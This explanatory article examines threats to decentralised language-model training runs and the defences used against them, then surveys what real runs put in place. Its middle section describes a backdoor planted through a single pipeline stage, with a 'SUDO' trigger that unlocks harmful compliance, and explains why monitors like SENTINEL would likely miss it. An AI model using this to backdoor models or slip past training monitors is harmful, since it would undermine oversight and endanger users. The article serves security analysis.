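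### How a pipeline works

The first stage turns a batch of text into activations, the numbers that represent the text inside the model, and sends them to the second stage. Each later stage processes the activations it receives and sends its own to the next, until the last stage compares the model's predictions with the real text. The stages then pass back gradients, which measure how each stage's output affected the error. Participants need these to update their own layers.

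Several participants usually hold copies of the same stage, process different text, and average their gradients for the layers they share. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes programs called trainers, which carry activations and gradients between stages. In a model with 7.5 billion parameters, the activations for one sequence of 4,096 tokens take up 67 megabytes. Sending them over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about five seconds, or about a hundredth of that with compression.

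Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each hold one stage of a tiny model. Ana multiplies her input by 2, Ben subtracts 4, and Carla multiplies by 5. The input is 3 and the correct answer is 12. The loss is half the squared error, and the gradient for a multiplier is the gradient arriving at that stage times the stage's input.

| | Ben is honest | Ben reverses the sign of his output |
|---|---|---|
| Ana sends Ben | 6 | 6 |
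| Ben sends Carla | 2 | −2 |
| Carla's answer | 10 | −10 |
| Error | −2 | −22 |
| Gradient for Carla's multiplier | −4 | 44 |
| Carla sends back | −10 | −110 |
| Gradient for Ana's multiplier | −30 | −330 |

Carla did her work correctly, but her gradient is now 11 times too large and has the wrong sign. Ana's is 11 times too large as well, although she finished her part before Ben cheated.

### Why federated defences lose their basis

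Lu and colleagues point out that most organisers can afford only one pipeline. Each stage then has a single participant, so there is nothing to compare using a median or Krum. Activations also vary more with the text than gradients do, so an honest participant's output may be far from the average. A federated participant sends one update per round, whereas every batch in a pipeline crosses each boundary between stages twice, which makes 30 crossings per batch for a model with 16 stages. An attacker could interfere at almost any of them.

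If several participants hold each stage, the organiser can still use robust aggregation on the gradients for that stage's layers. But in the example, the organiser might reject Carla's gradient as an outlier even though Ben caused the error.

### Repeating the previous stage's work

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned language models across six machines, with a dishonest participant in one of the middle stages. The attacker either reversed the signs of its activations or sent back random noise as gradients. At an attack rate of 70%, reversed signs raised the perplexity of a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model trained on abstracts of scientific papers from 35 to 843, and noise raised it to 275. At a rate of 30%, both attacked models did better than the unattacked one. Lu and colleagues suspect that the unattacked model had overfitted during the long training, which makes it a poor baseline.

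The defence gives each participant a copy of the previous stage's layers. Carla would hold Ben's stage as well as her own, and Ben would send her both his input and his output. She would recompute 6 − 4 = 2, see that Ben had sent −2, and report the error. Ben could hide this by claiming that his input was 2, since 2 − 4 = −2, so Carla also gets Ana's output directly, which shows that Ben's input was 6.

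When Carla raises an alarm, Ben may have cheated, but Carla may also have made a false accusation, or Ana may have sent her and Ben different numbers. Lu and colleagues add a trusted server that relays every message, which rules out Ana but leaves both Ben and Carla under suspicion. The run then skips both of their stages for that batch instead of restarting the batch. In tests on four models, this kept perplexity below that of the unattacked models, perhaps because skipping layers reduced overfitting.

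In one comparison, *SENTINEL* estimates that this duplication cuts training speed from about 13,000 tokens per second to 6,500. Lu and colleagues say that it detects every false message, but they argue this from the design and didn't test detection separately. The argument also assumes one attacker. If Ben and Carla work together, Carla can stay silent, and nobody else has a copy of Ben's stage. Unless the participants' hardware gives matching results, they also have to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can hide small changes within that tolerance.

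### Monitoring the messages between stages

*SENTINEL*, which researchers at Pluralis published in March 2026, checks participants' work without repeating it. Its verifiers are the trainers, trusted programs that already handle every message between stages. They check whether each message looks normal, which they can do on ordinary processors. For a 4-billion-parameter model, *SENTINEL* estimates that a trainer costs about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a participant's machine.

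Training starts with a warm-up in which everyone is honest. During this time, the verifier for each stage builds a running average m of the stage's activations:

new m = βm + (1 − β) × (average activations of the stage's participants)

It does the same for gradients. In the main tests, β was 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients. After the warm-up, the verifier measures how far each new message is from m. It uses four measures, including the average absolute difference and the share of entries with the opposite sign. Honest messages differ from m too, because every batch contains different text, so the verifier checks whether the distance is unusual for that stage. It flags a message if

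|distance − median| ≥ k × (q₃ − q₁)

The median and the quartiles q₁ and q₃ come from recent honest distances. If q₁ is 0.9, the median is 1.0, q₃ is 1.2 and k is 1.5, the margin is 0.45. The verifier then flags any distance of 0.55 or less, or 1.45 or more. The lower limit can catch a free rider who sends the running average, since the distance would be zero. SENTINEL keeps adjusting k to hold false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%.

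When a verifier flags Ben, it warns the verifiers after him to treat that batch as tainted, so that they don't blame Carla. During the backward pass, the verifiers replace the batch's gradients with their stored average. They ban a participant after five violations, or immediately if a message is extremely far from normal. A long enough run of normal messages cancels a violation.

### How well the monitoring works

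In the main tests, 128 participants trained a 600-million-parameter Llama-3 model, with eight participants for each of 16 stages. Two of the eight were hostile. The table gives the final loss and the F1 score (as a percentage).

| What the attackers sent | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.82 | 3.82 | – |
| Activations of zero | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
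| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 94% |
| Gradients with subtle noise | 4.18 | 3.94 | 88% |
| Gradients with all signs reversed | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0% |
| Gradients with 1% of signs flipped at random | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

*SENTINEL* acknowledges that weak attacks may go undetected but argues that they do little harm. It proves, under simplifying assumptions, that undetected attackers can change the result only by an amount proportional to the detection threshold. But the undetected attack in the last row raised perplexity by about 18%. That is mild compared with the damage in the second row, but an organiser would probably want to prevent it.

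The paper reports F1 scores consistently above 90% in its introduction and above 85% in its conclusion, but some of its results are lower. F1 was between 87% and 90% on three datasets when three of every eight participants carried out mixed attacks. With the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters and 176 participants, SENTINEL missed almost a third of the attackers, for an F1 of 80%, though the final loss was within 0.05 of an unattacked model's. In a 1.2-billion-parameter run, it caught none of the attackers who added noise to their activations. When attackers in that run sent old activations, most of the participants it flagged were honest.

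The running average is essential. Replacing it with the average of the current messages cut F1 against old activations to 37.5% and raised the loss to 6.25. The researchers also tested attackers who knew the method, kept a copy of the running average and drifted away from it in a fixed direction. SENTINEL caught them all, but their attack was crude enough to wreck an unprotected model.

### What the monitor has to trust

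SENTINEL's verifiers must be honest, and so must whoever runs the first and last stages, which handle the text and compute the loss. The warm-up took 1,000 of the 5,000 training steps in the main tests, because starting detection earlier caused many false alarms. A longer run might not need a proportionally longer warm-up, but the organiser must be able to run at least one complete pipeline on its own.

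SENTINEL requires that fewer than half of the participants at each stage be hostile, however few attackers there are overall. The tests met this condition by placing the same number of attackers at every stage. If an organiser instead assigned 128 participants at random to 16 stages of eight, and 32 of them were hostile, there would be a more than 80% chance that at least one stage had four or more attackers. SENTINEL could then fail badly at that stage, because it treats simultaneous alarms about more than half of a stage's participants as a natural change in the data and clears those participants.

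*SENTINEL* proves that, with p stages of d participants each, random assignment keeps every stage safe with probability at least 1 − ε if the number of attackers is no more than

dp/2 − p√((d/2) × ln(p/ε))

With 16 stages of eight participants and ε = 5%, this number is negative, so the formula gives no guarantee. With 100 participants per stage, it allows 528 attackers among 1,600 participants, or 33%. An organiser who wants this guarantee therefore needs far more participants per stage than the tests used.

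Another way to locate sabotage is to send each batch through randomly chosen participants and record its loss, as Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) propose in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*. In their toy model, with five stages of five participants, a normal batch has an average loss of 4.5 and an attacker raises it by 10%. With one attacker, the attacker's batches would average 4.95. Those of honest participants at other stages would average 4.59, because a fifth of them also pass through the attacker. They tested this only in a simulation without a real language model, and the method can't find an attacker who leaves the loss unchanged.

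### A backdoor from one stage

Federated learning researchers had already studied a similar arrangement, split learning, in which a client with private data trains the first layers and a server trains the rest. In *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (2023), Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek tried to use the server to plant backdoors in small image classifiers. Their best attack on handwritten digits always worked, but most of their other attacks had little success. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) describes a later attack in which the server manipulates the gradients it sends back.

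*Dullahan* (Pu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives the attacker only the middle layers, much like an intermediate stage in a pipeline. The attacker trains honestly and keeps the activations it receives. It uses a small public dataset to imitate the client's first layers and work out which activations a trigger would produce. After training ends, it adjusts its own layers so that those activations lead to the answer it wants. The paper reports a considerable success rate on three image datasets. A monitor like SENTINEL would have nothing to detect, because every message during training is genuine. The organiser of an open run could still compare the finished copies of each stage if several participants hold that stage.

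*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, by researchers at Gensyn and several universities, extended the idea to a language model in April 2026. They divided a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model into four stages during fine-tuning on financial conversations. The attacker held only the second stage and never saw the text or the model's answers. The attack had two parts:

1. Before fine-tuning started, the attacker took the public base model, froze the other three stages, and trained the second to make the model answer harmful requests containing the word "SUDO". The attacker then subtracted the original weights from the new ones.
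2. During fine-tuning, the attacker added a tenth of this difference to the second stage every 25 steps, until it had added all of it.

The finished model complied with 94% of harmful requests containing the trigger. A model fine-tuned without an attack complied with about 20%, so fine-tuning alone weakened its safety training. The attack barely changed the validation loss. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of the prompts. Adding the whole difference at once instead caused an obvious jump in the loss, and safety training then removed the backdoor.

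The attack would be harder during pretraining. The attacker needs a copy of the other stages to prepare the difference, and those stages keep changing. In a system like Agora, the attacker may not have a copy unless the organiser publishes intermediate versions. The experiment also had only one participant per stage. With eight per stage, the attacker would have to get the change past seven honest participants holding the same layers.

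### Whether monitoring would notice it

Nobody seems to have published a test of SENTINEL, or of any similar monitor, against this backdoor. *SENTINEL* excludes backdoors from its scope, and the paper that introduced this backdoor tested no defences. Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle* argues that verification systems based on learning "may not provide any security" against such attacks. Gensyn develops tools for exact recomputation, so this conclusion suits its business, but there are good reasons to expect SENTINEL to perform poorly against this backdoor.

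SENTINEL compares activations from the training text. If the trigger never appears in that text, the verifier never checks the activations that set off the backdoor. It can detect only the backdoor's side effects on ordinary text, and the nearly unchanged loss suggests that these are small.

The running average also adapts quickly. With β = 0.9, messages from before the previous injection make up only 0.9²⁵, or 7%, of the average by the next injection. If the attacker is alone at a stage, the average follows the attacker's own changes. With honest participants at the same stage, it would follow them less closely, so the attacker's activations might gradually stand out. Repeating the Gensyn experiment with verifiers, first with one participant per stage and then with eight, would show how much the honest participants help.

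Duplicating computation is more likely to expose the backdoor. In Lu and colleagues' design, the next participant keeps its own copy of the attacker's layers and trains it honestly. Once the attacker secretly changes its own weights, the two copies give different outputs, even on text without the trigger. The check would have to be strict enough to detect a small difference.

In IOTA, a validator picks a participant at random, repeats part of its training, and checks the cosine similarity between their activations. If an attacker adds a component at right angles to the honest output and a tenth as long, the similarity would fall only to 1/√1.01, or about 0.995, so a loose threshold would let it pass. Validators also copy participants' weights at regular synchronisation points. If the attacker changes its layers while no validator is checking, the validator may copy the altered weights and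 then reproduce the attacker's activations exactly.

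## What INTELLECT-1, Psyche, Covenant-72B and other runs put in place

The organisers of real open runs have adopted few of the defences described so far. Some admitted only participants they had approved and accepted whatever updates those participants sent, while others let in strangers and tested their updates.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
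| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 30 providers, up to 14 machines at once | Approved participants |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion of a planned 20 trillion | Not given | Approved participants |
| First Gauntlet run (2025) | 1.2 billion | 100–200 billion | Best 15 in each round | Anyone |
| Pluralis's Node-0 (2025) | 7.5 billion | 36 billion | 303 | The public, through an admission service |
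| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70, up to 20 in each round | Anyone with the hardware |

### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over 42 days in October and November 2024. The run started with four machines and grew to 14, each with eight H100 GPUs, on three continents.

INTELLECT-1's main protection against malicious contributors was that Prime Intellect had to approve them. Jaghouar and colleagues thank companies such as Hugging Face for lending computing power, but they also thank many contributors under online pseudonyms. Prime Intellect may have known who these people were, but an outside auditor doesn't and has to rely on the company's judgement.

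All the machines joined a virtual private network, mainly because their communication software worked only over a private network. The network also encrypted traffic between them, which kept outsiders from reading or changing messages, but it did not protect against a dishonest participant already inside. It slowed transfers between continents, and Jaghouar and colleagues suggest using public internet addresses instead. A run that does so has to encrypt messages and confirm their senders some other way.

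Each machine sent a short signal, called a heartbeat, every two seconds. The system removed any machine from the group that was silent for six seconds. A machine that left on purpose sent a "deathrattle" so that the others didn't have to wait. If one failed during a merge, the rest tried again without it.

These features provide fault tolerance, which keeps a run going when honest machines crash or lose their connections. But a hostile participant can send every heartbeat on time, take part in every merge and still submit harmful numbers. Jaghouar and colleagues don't describe testing whether an update improved the model, using robust aggregation or repeating any participant's work to check it. The run's cut-off for extreme values was only part of its compression, and a participant can get past it by scaling up a whole block of numbers.

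New participants were also vulnerable when they joined. A newcomer copied the model and the outer optimiser's state from any active participant while everyone else paused, which took 30 to 60 minutes. A dishonest participant could have handed over altered weights, and the newcomer would then have trained from the wrong starting point. Comparing hashes of the weights from several participants would reveal this with almost no extra computation or data transfer, as long as honest copies matched exactly. Jaghouar and colleagues don't mention such a comparison.

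The one serious incident reported was the simultaneous loss of four of the 12 machines, which disrupted training and led the team to restart from a saved copy. Nobody suggested malice, but an attacker who controlled a third of the machines could cause the same disruption by disconnecting them all at once. An organiser who bans several suspects at once risks a similar disruption.

### Psyche and Consilience

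Consilience was the first big run on Psyche, Nous Research's network for training models over the internet. Nous Research planned to train it on 20 trillion tokens. The version that Lidin and colleagues compared with Covenant-72B was trained on 1.2 trillion, or about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP instead of the planned 4.8 × 10²⁴. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research called the run a milestone and announced that it would now train several models in parallel.

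A program on the Solana blockchain, called the coordinator, keeps the list of participants. At each step it publishes a random number that determines which text each participant trains on and which participants act as witnesses. Each witness records whose results arrived and sends the coordinator a compressed copy. If too few witnesses report, the coordinator stops the training phase and some participants save the model.

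The witnesses compress their records with a Bloom filter, a row of bits that starts as all zeros. To add a result, a witness runs several hash functions on it. Each gives a position in the row, and the witness sets the bits at those positions to 1. Anyone can later check whether a result was added by looking at the bits at its positions. If any of them is 0, the witness never added the result, and if all are 1, it probably did.

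Suppose the row has 12 bits and there are two hash functions. Ana's result sets bits 2 and 7, and Ben's sets bits 4 and 9. Carla's result would set bits 4 and 11, and since bit 11 is still 0, her result never arrived. Dan's result hasn't arrived either, but it would set bits 2 and 9, which Ana's and Ben's results already set, so the filter wrongly counts it as received. With four of the 12 bits set, the chance of this mistake is (4/12)², or 11%. With 1,000 bits, seven hash functions and 20 results, at most 140 bits are set, and the chance is at most (140/1,000)⁷, or about one in a million.

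A Bloom filter can therefore show, reliably and in very little space, that a result reached the witness, but not that the result is correct. If Ana sends a file of random numbers, the file still has a hash, and every witness can truthfully confirm that it arrived.

Health checks have the same limitation. If Ana's result doesn't arrive, the participants waiting for it tell the coordinator. After enough complaints, the coordinator removes her, and others train on her text. This catches a crashed machine or a free rider who sends nothing, but not a free rider who sends noise. A large enough group of dishonest participants could presumably use false complaints to remove an honest one.

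Nous Research did plan to check the results themselves. Its launch description lists "verifying", meaning repeating work and comparing the results, as one of the participants' three jobs. Further on, the same post calls a practical version "still an open problem". The plan was to have two participants process the same text and compare their compressed results by three measures:

- The Jaccard index is the number of positions that both participants sent, divided by the number that at least one of them sent.
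- The Manhattan distance adds up the sizes of the differences between their values.
- The Hamming distance counts the positions at which their values differ.

In this made-up example, each participant sends the signs of three of six entries. Rounding makes the honest participant choose position 5 instead of position 4, while the attacker deliberately reverses the sign at position 1.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Jaccard | Manhattan | Hamming |
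|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Honest participant | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Attacker | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The attacker's result looks at least as close to the checker's as the honest participant's does on all three measures. A real attacker's result would also contain ordinary rounding differences, but any limit still has to accept the honest participants whose results vary most. Nous Research acknowledges that a loose limit would allow "subtle and consistent influence by attackers", and says experiments are still needed to show how much an attacker could achieve this way.

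Nous Research also warns that an attacker could make differences cancel out in the Manhattan distance. Differences can't literally cancel, because the distance adds up their absolute values, but an attacker could keep the total down despite one large change by matching the expected values more closely elsewhere.

Psyche leaves little time to check results. Its participants start each step while their results from the previous one are still being sent, and a result from step 0 changes the model at step 2. That is enough time to compare the results of two participants who worked on the same text in parallel, but a checker chosen afterwards would have to repeat the whole computation in about the time of one step.

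Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes improvements that let the network train more kinds of model, but it doesn't mention a working check on results. Consilience's main known defence against false updates was therefore the approval of participants, as it was for INTELLECT-1.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B had no list of approved participants, so it relied on Gauntlet to judge updates.

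Lidin and colleagues counted 70 participants by their identities on Bittensor, the blockchain network that handled the payments. They call this a lower bound because an identity can change owners. But one person can also register several identities, so there could be fewer than 70 independent people.

On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update in each round and Gauntlet selected 16.9 of those updates for averaging, leaving out about three in ten. The limit of 20 per round explains only some of these exclusions, since an average of three places went unused. Lidin and colleagues mention failed checks, poor updates and suspected copying as reasons for rejection. They don't say how many of the rejected participants were dishonest and how many had slow or faulty machines, so we can't judge from the rejection rate how well Gauntlet distinguishes the two groups.

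Keeping a few more participants than the run needed let another contributor take over in the next round when one dropped out or failed a check.

The run also adjusted the length of each update relative to the median length. Lidin and colleagues give no formula, but the simplest version would be:

scaled Δᵢ = Δᵢ × (median length / ‖Δᵢ‖)

Suppose five contributors send updates with lengths of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 40, the last from an attacker. The attacker's update makes up 91% of the total length. The median is 1.0, so after scaling every update has a length of 1.0 and the attacker's share is 20%. Scaling to the mean would also give each contributor an equal share, but the mean is 8.8, so the attacker would still make every update almost nine times too long. To push the median outside the honest range, an attacker would have to control at least half of the contributors.

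The formula also lengthens very short updates. It would scale a free rider's faint noise up to full size, and only Gauntlet's other tests could keep that noise out.

Lidin and colleagues report that equalising the lengths of participants' updates in the earlier 1.2-billion-parameter run greatly reduced the effect of hostile or faulty participants, but they give no figures for the reduction. They also report that it didn't slow learning in a simulation where every participant was honest.

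Someone still has to run the tests, and in the earlier run the validator with the largest deposit chose the updates and told newcomers where to find a saved copy of the model. Lidin and colleagues expected to share out these jobs in later versions. Their report on Covenant-72B again refers to "the validator" that selects the updates, but doesn't say whether that validator was still chosen by deposit size.

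A dishonest validator in this position could favour its accomplices. Adding an unpublished update unnoticed would be harder, because participants download the selected updates and calculate the new weights themselves. Newcomers would be more exposed, since they have no earlier copy of the weights to compare with the one they receive.

Participants kept their updates in their own storage accounts, all with Cloudflare, which gave every upload a reliable timestamp. But an account's owner can normally delete its contents, so anyone who wants to trace a backdoor later needs to have kept copies.

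Two changes during the run show how hard it can be to interpret odd behaviour. Participation fell below what the organisers had planned for, so they held the learning rate steady for 13,500 inner steps. Later the loss stopped improving, and they reduced the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, which helped. Lidin and colleagues don't suggest that an attack caused this plateau, but slow sabotage might look much the same, and an organiser might respond to it in the same way.

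### The dispute over Bittensor

Lidin and colleagues report no attack on the model. On 9 April 2026, after the run, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor, the network that had paid for the run. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network alone, stopping the token payments to Covenant's projects and shutting down some of their infrastructure. The price of Bittensor's token fell 15% within two hours.

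Steeves denied being able to stop those payments, The Block reported in *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. The two had worked together before, and both helped write the paper on Gauntlet.

Whoever is right, the dispute shows a weakness in security that depends on payment. Gauntlet deters cheating because a low rating reduces a participant's later earnings. If participants think the payments may stop, they have less to lose from a low rating, and the honest ones have less reason to stay.

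### Pluralis's public run and later projects

Pluralis's Node-0 run lasted more than three weeks and used over 1,700 consumer GPUs. Each participant held only some of the model's layers. An admission service authorised machines to join, and the run checked the integrity of their software. Snewin calls this a "weak form of verification". It is weak because the owner controls the machine and may be able to report the approved program while running another.

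Node-0's greatest difficulty was keeping honest machines synchronized. Participants with the same layers were supposed to average their gradients, but connections failed so often that some averaged with only a tenth of their peers. Training continued, and their copies of the layers diverged. Two honest participants could then send different gradients for the same text, which makes a dishonest one harder to detect.

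Lidin and colleagues had met this problem in an early version of Gauntlet, which let participants' models drift from the validator's. They couldn't tell whether a bad score came from a bad update or from that drift, so they required everyone to hold the same weights.

Pluralis reduced the drift by having participants average a small sample of their weights every five steps. A dishonest participant can therefore interfere by sending false weights as well as false gradients. Pluralis also expelled anyone who failed two merges in a row, a rule more likely to remove an honest participant with a poor connection than an attacker with a good one.

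Snewin wrote that Pluralis should eventually add checks on each group of layers and training methods that tolerate hostile participants. Pluralis has since published SENTINEL and trained Pluralis-8B. The published tests of SENTINEL used smaller models and planted attackers, so they don't show how well it would protect a run the size of Pluralis-8B from real attackers.

Gensyn accepted much slower training of OPEN-1B so that anyone could repeat its steps exactly. Orion-100B's run was too short to test a defence against slow attacks. Prime Intellect moved away from open pretraining. In INTELLECT-2, outside machines mostly generated answers for reinforcement learning, so the checks applied to those answers instead of to weight updates. The company then trained INTELLECT-3 centrally, according to Epoch AI.

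### Defences by run

| Run | Defences against crashes | Defences against false updates | Main gaps | Reported trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Heartbeats; retried merges; saved copies | Approval; private network | No check on updates | Loss of four machines out of 12 |
| Consilience | Witnesses; health checks | Approval; repeated work planned | No working check on results at launch | None in Nous Research's posts |
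| First Gauntlet run | Ranked reserves | Loss and assigned-text tests; equal lengths; signs only | Backdoors; one leading validator | None beyond unreliable participants |
| Node-0 | Partial merges; rerouted batches | Admission service; software check | No check on gradients or activations | Frequent failed merges; drifting weights |
| Covenant-72B | Ranked reserves | Gauntlet; scaling by median length | Backdoors; no exact repetition of work | Low participation; plateau; later dispute over payments |

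### What a benchmark score can show

Lidin and colleagues tested the three largest of these models and two trained in conventional data centres in the same way. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU. On HellaSwag, a model has to choose the most sensible continuation of a text.

| Model | Who supplied the computers | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved participants | 32.7% | 70.3% |
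| Consilience | Approved participants | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| LLM360 K2 (65 billion parameters) | One organisation | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Meta | 65.6% | 84.3% |

The permissionless run produced the best of the three internet-trained models, which is an achievement given that anyone could join. Its good scores rule out sabotage severe enough to stop the model from learning, and make it unlikely that most of the updates were empty.

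Benchmark scores reveal little about smaller amounts of cheating. If 5% of the updates in Covenant-72B had been worthless, the run would have lost the benefit of roughly 55 billion tokens. That would probably have changed its scores by less than the gaps of two to four points on HellaSwag, which Lidin and colleagues attribute mainly to differences in data and training methods. A backdoor with a made-up trigger wouldn't show up in the scores at all.

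A poor score isn't evidence of tampering either. Consilience had used almost five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 but did worse on all seven benchmarks that Lidin and colleagues ran. Nous Research had chosen its training text for breadth instead of benchmark results, and deliberately left out the usual final stage of training on selected high-quality text. Those choices may explain the gap, but nobody could confirm that from the scores.

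A comparison with a matching run on trusted machines is more informative. The model from the first Gauntlet run scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, the same as a conventionally trained model of its size, and Node-0's loss stayed close to that of a centrally trained model. But participants in a Gauntlet run can process more text than the organiser asks for, so extra work by some could hide damage by others. Lidin and colleagues could only estimate that the participants had processed between 100 and 200 billion tokens, so an auditor can't establish how much text went into that model, or which text.

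The absence of reported attacks also depends on whether anyone checked for them. Nobody tested the content of INTELLECT-1's updates, so a careful attacker would have left almost no evidence.

### Whether distrust will limit these runs

Epoch AI named three obstacles to training over the internet: slow connections, unreliable and mismatched machines, and problems of trust and coordination. It expected that the last two "won't ultimately impede training at scale". The supporting note cites engineering work on unreliable machines but gives no argument about dishonest ones.

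Covenant-72B has since strengthened Epoch AI's case, because it finished at a larger scale than INTELLECT-1 without an approved list. The tests it used should also scale reasonably well. Suppose a network grew 300-fold, from 20 contributors per round to 6,000. If measuring the loss takes about 1% of the work of repeating an update, testing everyone in every round would require the equivalent of 60 contributors' machines.

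People who build these systems are more worried about untrusted participants. Arun and colleagues argue that a market in computing power from untrusted suppliers needs a scalable way to verify their work. Snewin thinks the organiser of an open system must assume that some participants are hostile, such as a worker who sends random gradients to save effort. They all work for companies whose plans depend on solving this problem, so they have a reason to stress it, but they also have first-hand experience of it.

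These views conflict less than they seem to. Epoch AI was asking whether such runs can become very large, while the builders are asking whether anyone should rely on the resulting model. A backdoor in the model would not stop a run from growing.

Epoch AI used Bitcoin's roughly $30 billion of equipment as a guide to how much computing power a decentralised network might attract. Size alone doesn't settle whether a training network could safely accept work from strangers. Bitcoin can do so because anyone can check a miner's answer in a fraction of a second, but no comparably quick check exists for a training update. Attackers have had little reason to target open training runs so far, since Covenant-72B performs about as well as a model from 2023. An open run that came close to the best current models would be a much more valuable target.
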